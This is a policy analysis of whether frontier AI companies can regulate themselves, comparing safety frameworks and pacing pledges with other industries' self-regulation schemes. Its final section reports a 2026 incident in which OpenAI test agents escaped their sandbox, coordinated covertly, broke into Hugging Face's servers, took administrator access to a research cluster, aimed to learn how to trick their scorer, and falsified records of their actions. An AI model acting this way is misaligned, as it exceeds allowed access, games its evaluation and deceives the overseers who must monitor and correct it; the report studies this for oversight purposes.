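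Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy by July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Others loosened it at a convenient time. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3, a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one added little to the risk. This may be right, but an outsider who had relied on the earlier standard could do nothing about the change.

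Flexibility has advantages, since many early rules about a new technology will turn out to be wrong. A company that revises its policy in public still risks its reputation. Legislatures amend their rules too, but a company subject to a statute has to persuade someone else that the change is a good idea.

OpenAI dealt with competition by writing an exception into its rules. The April 2025 clause lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. OpenAI said that it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". The overall risk also must not meaningfully rise, which suggests OpenAI reasoned that once people can get a dangerous capability from an unprotected model, restricting a second model prevents less harm. Fortune reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

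In the two-company game, this clause is a matching strategy. It could even make B more careful, because B can't count on getting the full 4 for skipping if it knows A will follow. But this deters only a rival that cares what OpenAI does. A company with little to lose could release a dangerous model anyway, and every developer with a similar clause could then lower its own standards to just above that company's. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the clause's conditions.

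Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It said in its announcement that it had hoped crossing a capability threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which would help it persuade governments and other companies to act. But in biology, it said, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

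Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Its ASL-3 protections had proved affordable for one company, but those it had sketched for more dangerous models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

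Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections, it will match or exceed those protections, and delay if necessary. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay. These promises don't commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation in the game. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and also that it will often lack the information to know which case it is in.

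By Anthropic's own account, the situation it was worried about had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before keeping it would have required a great sacrifice. Critics can treat this as proof that voluntary promises fail under pressure, while defenders can say that Anthropic honestly corrected a promise that no company could have kept alone. That defence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it accepts the main argument for regulation, which is that companies can't keep such promises without outside help. Anthropic accepts this too. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

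### What did Anthropic's delay cost?

Competition leaves a leading company some room to slow down on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

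Anthropic postponed one training run but continued the rest of its research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, thought the postponement would make little difference to the race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's model estimated a median effect of two to three days on when dangerous capabilities would arrive, though the group suspected this was slightly too low.

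On the same day, Anthropic announced another measure that may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lifland's group estimated that keeping up such a wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

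Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written about the benefits of gaining "even an extra year or two". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

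These estimates all come from one group's model and are very uncertain. Days of delay are also a poor measure of what Anthropic said it wanted. If six weeks of work make its weights much harder to steal, the pause was worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. A company in the simple game would never take a precaution that its rivals were free to skip. Anthropic did, but the estimates suggest that it gave up little of its lead by doing so.

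Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This fits Amodei's view that markets can reward responsible behaviour, but one morning's trading is too little evidence to rule out that investors simply thought the delay hardly mattered.

OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks in summer 2026, and Anthropic paused some of its own after Claude took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. So a company can act cautiously on its own despite competition, especially after something has gone wrong. But all these pauses were limited, whereas the promise that Anthropic withdrew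 in February would have required it to stay paused until the safeguards were ready, however long that took, while its rivals caught up.

### Why can't companies agree to slow down together?

In September 2026, an agreement between the companies to address the problem briefly looked possible. Amodei published his first essay on pacing on a Saturday. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI had publicly agreed to his call for the industry to slow down.

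Six days later, on 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. But competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel limiting supply, because customers get less for their money than they would if the companies raced. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that there was an agreement, and similar opinions expressed in public by several chief executives may not be enough. The lawsuit only alleges that the companies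 broke the law.

A good motive does not reliably protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that arguments against competition in an industry should go to Congress, which can grant an exemption. Companies may lawfully agree on some safety standards and share some research, but an agreement on how fast to improve their products is closer to what the law prohibits.

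Companies can, however, jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all down, because American courts protect joint lobbying. If the law then required a 60-day wait, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, though a private agreement to wait 60 days could be treated as one. This helps explain why Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" in its statement after the summer's incidents.

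Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one. He had a point, because antitrust law does not stop a company from taking precautions by itself. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

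A waiver would solve only part of the problem. Two companies that agreed to keep the safeguard would each still gain 1 by secretly skipping it, so they would need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. Cartels often collapse because their members have the same incentive to cheat. Competitors could hire an independent inspector and write penalties into a contract, but if these were strong enough to prevent cheating, the companies would have built something much like a private regulator, and it would bind only those that chose to join.

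### Do the people who judge safety profit from release?

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judging ambiguous evidence, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. At most frontier developers, the people who make this judgment work for the company and benefit if it succeeds. The conflict-of-interest argument is that they will tend to resolve doubts in favour of release. They need not be dishonest to do this, because people are more easily persuaded by a reassuring interpretation when a great deal depends on it. The financial stakes are high. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that while Amodei was calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

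Companies can reduce such conflicts without government help. Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and individual reviewers who have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic must show each complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. Its agreements with employees may not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These rules help protect against concealment, but they do less to keep conflicts from affecting the decision itself, which the company still makes.

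Some supporters of regulation also have conflicts of interest. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft helped write the 2023 white paper that Anderljung and colleagues summarised, which argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Readers might suspect those companies of seeking rules that suited them. Anderljung and colleagues called such suspicion "healthy" and listed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, among the problems they had not solved.

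In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves, because self-governance would not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had seen it fail at OpenAI, where the board was legally responsible for a nonprofit mission and had the power to dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and almost all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within a week, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

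They had taken part in the dispute and had a reputation to defend. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded that worries about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal, and that he and the board had lost trust in each other. The episode is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI put profit before safety in any particular decision, but much better evidence about the strength of internal checks. A board with full legal authority could not uphold its decision against employees and investors who stood to lose from it, and there is little reason to think a safety committee with only advisory powers would do better.

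Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, covered the departure in its newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

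By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson's testimony deserves attention because few jobs give a closer view of how a company turns test results into a public statement about safety. But a broken culture is a general charge that doesn't identify a rule OpenAI violated or a model it should have held back. People who resign in protest are also not typical of the staff. The July statement helps here because its 1,386 signatories still worked in the industry. They criticized their employers less harshly than Coxon or Robinson did, and blamed competitive pressure rather than bad faith. But they reached a similar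 conclusion about whether a company can be expected to slow down by itself.

### Who has the right to decide?

The arguments so far are about whether companies will make good decisions. Karpf asks instead who should set the pace of AI development, and whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. If a decision exposes everyone to a serious risk, the argument goes, everyone should have some say in it, but the public has no say in a private company, whose executives it did not choose and cannot remove. On this view, even a company that judged every risk correctly would lack the authority to decide for everyone else how much risk is acceptable.

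Legislators set limits on how carmakers design cars, so pointing out that other companies also make decisions affecting the public supports the case for outside regulation. A more serious objection to such regulation is that governments can also use this power badly. In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos, after Amazon told officials about a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Parekh writes that the models stayed off the market for twenty days. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) weighed the danger of trusting companies with huge commercial incentives against the danger of secretive government decisions with little public approval.

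An order of this kind comes from a public authority, but it gives the public hardly more say than a company's decision would. The legitimacy argument therefore supports government power only if it comes with published criteria, stated reasons and a right of appeal. Amodei now asks for something similar. He wants the government to be able to block a model's release or its use inside a company if the risk to the public is unacceptable, but only through a well-defined administrative process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

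Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring risk is so immature. He sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power but supports it because he thinks it would be worse to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities on the public's behalf.

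## What had other industries shown about self-regulation?

Both sides of the argument about AI companies draw on older industries. Wildeford cited early aviation in favour of voluntary frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues took their much stricter standard partly from nuclear power. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, investment banks, aircraft manufacturers and stockbrokers have all partly policed themselves, under very different amounts of government supervision. The chemical industry offers the best statistical evidence, because researchers could compare the companies that joined its scheme with the many that did not.

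### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that the codes emerged in industries the public distrusted or thought unsafe. Polls in the 1980s showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company suffered when a careless one had an accident.

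Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production line, or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. The association could expel members, but it expelled none for noncompliance in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Under their safety frameworks, AI companies also set their own targets and judge their own compliance.

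In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must send to the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the least toxic. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of industry, and subtracted the prediction from the actual figure, so a positive result meant that the facility was dirtier than similar ones. They averaged these results across each firm's facilities to give the firm a score, and compared how fast members' and non-members' scores improved.

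Members were dirtier than comparable firms at the start, though they may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. In the main models, they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because few firms joined or left after 1990, but it is a good reason not to conclude that joining made firms worse. King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress that its programme had not caused.

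King and Lenox thought membership could work as a "smoke screen". A poor performer could join and escape outside pressure, because the public could not tell which members had changed their behaviour.

A later study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), was more favourable. It followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership made accidents less likely. Firms that choose to join may differ from those that don't, so the researchers isolated the effect of membership by using regulatory pressure over pollution, which makes a firm more likely to join but should have no direct effect on accidents at its plants.

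The two findings are compatible. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. If this explains the difference, AI companies are likely to be better at preventing failures that damage their own business than misuse that mainly hurts strangers.

King and Lenox hoped that outside checks would make Responsible Care more effective, and from 2005 the programme required members to get third-party certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities before and after the change. They found no statistically significant average effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. A study of 821 plants, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*,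 found no discernible average effect on emissions either. A likely reason is that the auditors checked management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company has a programme for reducing waste without finding out whether it pollutes less. A third-party audit of whether an AI company followed a vague framework could have the same weakness.

Voluntary schemes can also weaken public oversight. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and that those inspections may have been more lenient.

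### How nuclear power plants inspect one another

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island. Although its members pay for it and their chief executives dominate its board, its inspections are much more demanding than Responsible Care's.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. About 20 people then inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loans from utilities, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for a single inspection. They spent two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and reviewing their report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies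 and looked at everything from maintenance to how managers responded to mistakes.

INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. The utilities' mutual insurer also charged less for plants with good grades, and a utility that left INPO would probably have lost its insurance.

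The system has changed somewhat since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, published a description of the current one in its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO now alternates full reviews with smaller visits, sizing the visiting team according to the plant's record, and monitors plants' data continuously in between. It has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million. It can suspend a member that refuses to fix serious problems. If it discovers a breach of federal rules that the utility has not reported, it must make sure the NRC finds out. INPO wrote this part of the report itself, so the description of its rules is more useful than its praise for their results.

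In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main scholarly account of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Rees judged the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body a surprising success. But as King and Lenox point out, Rees also described the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish companies INPO had failed to persuade.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems from December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO wrote letters, scheduled more inspections and met the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but got no satisfactory response. The plant kept running for more than two years after the first reports, until the NRC ordered it to shut in 1987. When the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives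 lost their jobs.

Devanney, in a blog post, gives the NRC less credit and attributes INPO's success to the Price-Anderson Act, under which reactor owners share the cost of compensating victims of a large accident at any one plant. Every owner has money at stake in every other owner's safety. The Act probably did matter, but it is a federal law, so on either account the government made it expensive for utilities to tolerate a dangerous plant.

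INPO's effect on safety is also hard to measure. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. But every American utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison, and public regulation also changed after Three Mile Island. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Outsiders can't easily settle these questions because INPO keeps plants' grades confidential to encourage frankness.

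### Supervision that banks could leave

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no legal authority to supervise the parent companies of the big investment banks. It therefore offered to let a bank's brokerage arm use a different method to calculate its capital, the funds that absorb losses, if the bank agreed to supervision of the whole group. According to ProPublica's *Flawed SEC Program Failed to Rein in Investment Banks*, the change relaxed the minimum capital requirements. According to the legal blog SEC Actions, joining also let the banks' European operations avoid oversight by the European Union. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all accepted.

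Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008, and JP Morgan bought it with financial support from the Federal Reserve. In September, Lehman announced that it would file for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch agreed to a takeover, and the last two banks in the SEC's voluntary supervision programme moved under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The programme had no banks left to supervise, and the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended it that month. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Cox said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that allowing banks to withdraw whenever they liked had weakened the programme from the beginning.

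The SEC's own auditors found problems that Cox's explanation does not cover. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), Bear Stearns collapsed while complying with the programme's capital and liquidity rules. SEC staff knew the firm had borrowed heavily, that its mortgage holdings exceeded its internal limits, and that its risk managers lacked staff and expertise. They did not make it reduce its borrowing or mortgage holdings. The SEC had also admitted Bear Stearns to the programme before finishing its inspection.

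The auditors did not try to establish what caused the collapse, but their findings suggest that compulsory membership alone would not have saved the programme, since a bank can comply fully with bad rules. Cox also had a reason to emphasise the SEC's lack of legal power, because the alternative was to blame the SEC. The two explanations are compatible, though, because supervisors may hesitate to make expensive demands of a company that can leave.

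### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation companies had no such exit. An American airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can refuse one. But the agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and Congress allows it to delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees. Boeing employees approved designs on the FAA's behalf. The Deepwater Horizon commission mentioned aviation's designated engineers, alongside INPO, as an example of industry expertise supplementing government.

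Boeing rushed to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from only one sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the FAA agreed to let Boeing leave the system out of pilots' manuals. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

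The FAA itself also failed. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the MAX before the FAA did. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with them.

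A regulator with full legal powers can therefore fail if it relies on the company for both its facts and its inspectors. The 737 MAX case is still a poor argument for returning to self-regulation, because Boeing's own checks failed before the FAA's did. Foreign authorities acted when the FAA would not, which suggests that having more than one regulator helps.

### Could AI companies have their own FINRA?

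Stockbroking has a form of self-regulation that companies cannot opt out of. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how it works and proposes an equivalent for AI.

Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. The industry pays for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, but the SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. FINRA submits major rule changes to the SEC, which invites public comment before deciding whether to approve them, often within a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA examines firms, fines them and can ban them from the business. A firm can appeal first within FINRA, then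 to the SEC and then to a federal court.

This system has not prevented scandals. In 1994 it emerged that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profits on each trade high. The SEC responded by requiring more public representatives on the self-regulatory body's board. Bernie Madoff's fraud also went undetected for years at a firm under this system, and FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas treats such failures as lessons a new body could use.

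Thomas wants Congress to create an agency to supervise AI and require every company above certain levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join a self-regulatory body. The Frontier Model Forum would become that body. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. If a model scored above a threshold on a test for biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before release. A developer that skipped them could face a fine or a suspension of the model, and the agency would have the final say.

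The plan would correct the main faults of Responsible Care, since membership would be compulsory and an outside authority could punish violations. Companies could also agree on safety rules without risking an antitrust case. Because models outgrow their tests within months, a body that can update a test immediately would cope better than a legislature.

But the proposal relies heavily on an agency that does not exist yet. The NRC has its own inspectors, so it can tell when INPO is too lenient. Thomas wants staff from AI companies to help write the audit rules because they know the technology best. If the agency could not check their work, it would be in much the same position as the FAA with Boeing.

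The small number of AI companies makes self-regulation harder in some ways. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members and argues, probably rightly, that an agency could watch them more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers. But suspending a leading AI company would disrupt a great many customers, whereas FINRA can ban a broker without most investors noticing. The AI company would also have far more influence over the body deciding whether to suspend it. Thomas suggests independent directors and strong whistleblower protection as remedies. The Deepwater Horizon commission's work suggests another, since it insisted that any safety institute for oil companies be separate from the industry's lobbying association.

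### What separated success from failure?

| Scheme | Could a company stay out? | Who checked? | Who could punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Yes | The company itself | The trade association, by expulsion |
| INPO | Not in practice, because of insurance | INPO staff and other utilities' employees | The insurer and the NRC |
| SEC bank programme | Yes | SEC staff | The SEC, but banks could withdraw |
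| 737 MAX certification | No | The FAA and Boeing employees acting for it | The FAA |
| FINRA | No | FINRA staff | FINRA and the SEC |

Compulsion seems necessary but not sufficient, since Boeing was required to have the MAX certified and it still crashed. Expert checking is not enough either, because SEC staff saw the problems at Bear Stearns and did little about them. INPO combined knowledgeable inspectors, a regulator willing to close a plant, and utilities that would pay for one another's accidents. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, similarly finds that effective schemes rely on outside pressure and impartial evaluation, and adds that they need a way to revise their rules.

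The US Navy is a partial exception. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, it introduced a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2011 it had lost no submarines certified under the programme. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, while a third group enforces the safety rules. An organisation can evidently police itself well if the people under pressure to deliver can't overrule the people responsible for safety. At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule them. The Navy also has no shareholders, and it can't lose customers to a competitor while it repairs a submarine.

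AI companies would find it harder to inspect one another than nuclear utilities did, though INPO may otherwise be the best fit of these models, because both industries have few companies and each company suffers when another has an accident. When utilities set up INPO, regulation limited competition between them, so they could lend one another engineers at little commercial risk. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic, they would see the research that Anthropic most wants to keep from OpenAI. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator raised the same worry about oil companies in 2011. An AI version would probably need full-time inspectors rather than engineers on loan from AI companies, and it would have to pay them salaries that compete with the industry's.

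AI systems also change faster than nuclear plants. INPO's inspectors return to the same reactors every two years and find mostly the same equipment, while an AI company may release several generations of models in that time.

Measurement may be a greater obstacle. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because factories had to report their emissions by weight, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Nuclear inspectors can count emergency shutdowns and measure radiation doses. AI has no comparable measure of how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. In Thomas's example, the body could easily require more tests from a developer whose model crossed the biological threshold, but the results may not be conclusive, as Anthropic found in biology. Until the science improves, AI inspectors may have to rely on checking procedures, as Responsible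 Care's auditors did.

Most of these systems also emerged from disasters that investigators could study. Bhopal led to Responsible Care, Three Mile Island to INPO and the loss of the *Thresher* to SUBSAFE. Between accidents, nuclear inspectors learn from hundreds of minor faults. Some of the harms that AI developers warn about could be sudden and irreversible, so regulators might not get the chance to learn from a first disaster. Even a clear warning does not guarantee action. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after one had crashed and the agency itself had forecast more crashes.

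## What did the AI incidents of 2026 add to the case?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) got out of the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack injured nobody, but it gave outsiders a real failure to examine, whereas much of the earlier argument had been about documents and incentives.

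### The break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, in May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep offline and separate from one another started exchanging messages on an internal software service. They also reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out the service, and security staff incidentally erased the messages when they rebuilt it. The leaders handling the outage did not know the agents had been using the service to exchange messages, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

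By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. Many were stuck on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and they began looking for help on other companies' systems. Over the next few days they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and by 19 July had full administrator access to a research cluster.

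OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

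Within hours the agents had found a way to get the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. In their written reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

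### What should have stopped it?

The main barrier was the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. OpenAI had tested it, but the agents found flaws that nobody had known about. There were few other safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately left off the filters and instructions that discourage hacking in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Leaving them off is sensible in such a test, but it makes monitoring more important.

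OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of the coding agent use by its staff, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. OpenAI admits that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

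The Preparedness Framework did little to prevent this, because it requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its Critical threshold. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. If the prototype was below that threshold, OpenAI could have followed this part of its framework and still had the accident.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its internal systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. In its public disclosure on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead says that OpenAI claims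 to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In both accounts, Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became the act, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

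| Kind of incident | Did the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises, such as a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | No, on what is known |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because it injured nobody |
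| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Debatable |

The last category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argued that the law therefore excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could still argue either way about whether the incident falls in this category. The agents falsified records of their own actions in more than 7% of the transcripts that the investigators had, but the fakes the investigators saw were easy to spot, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

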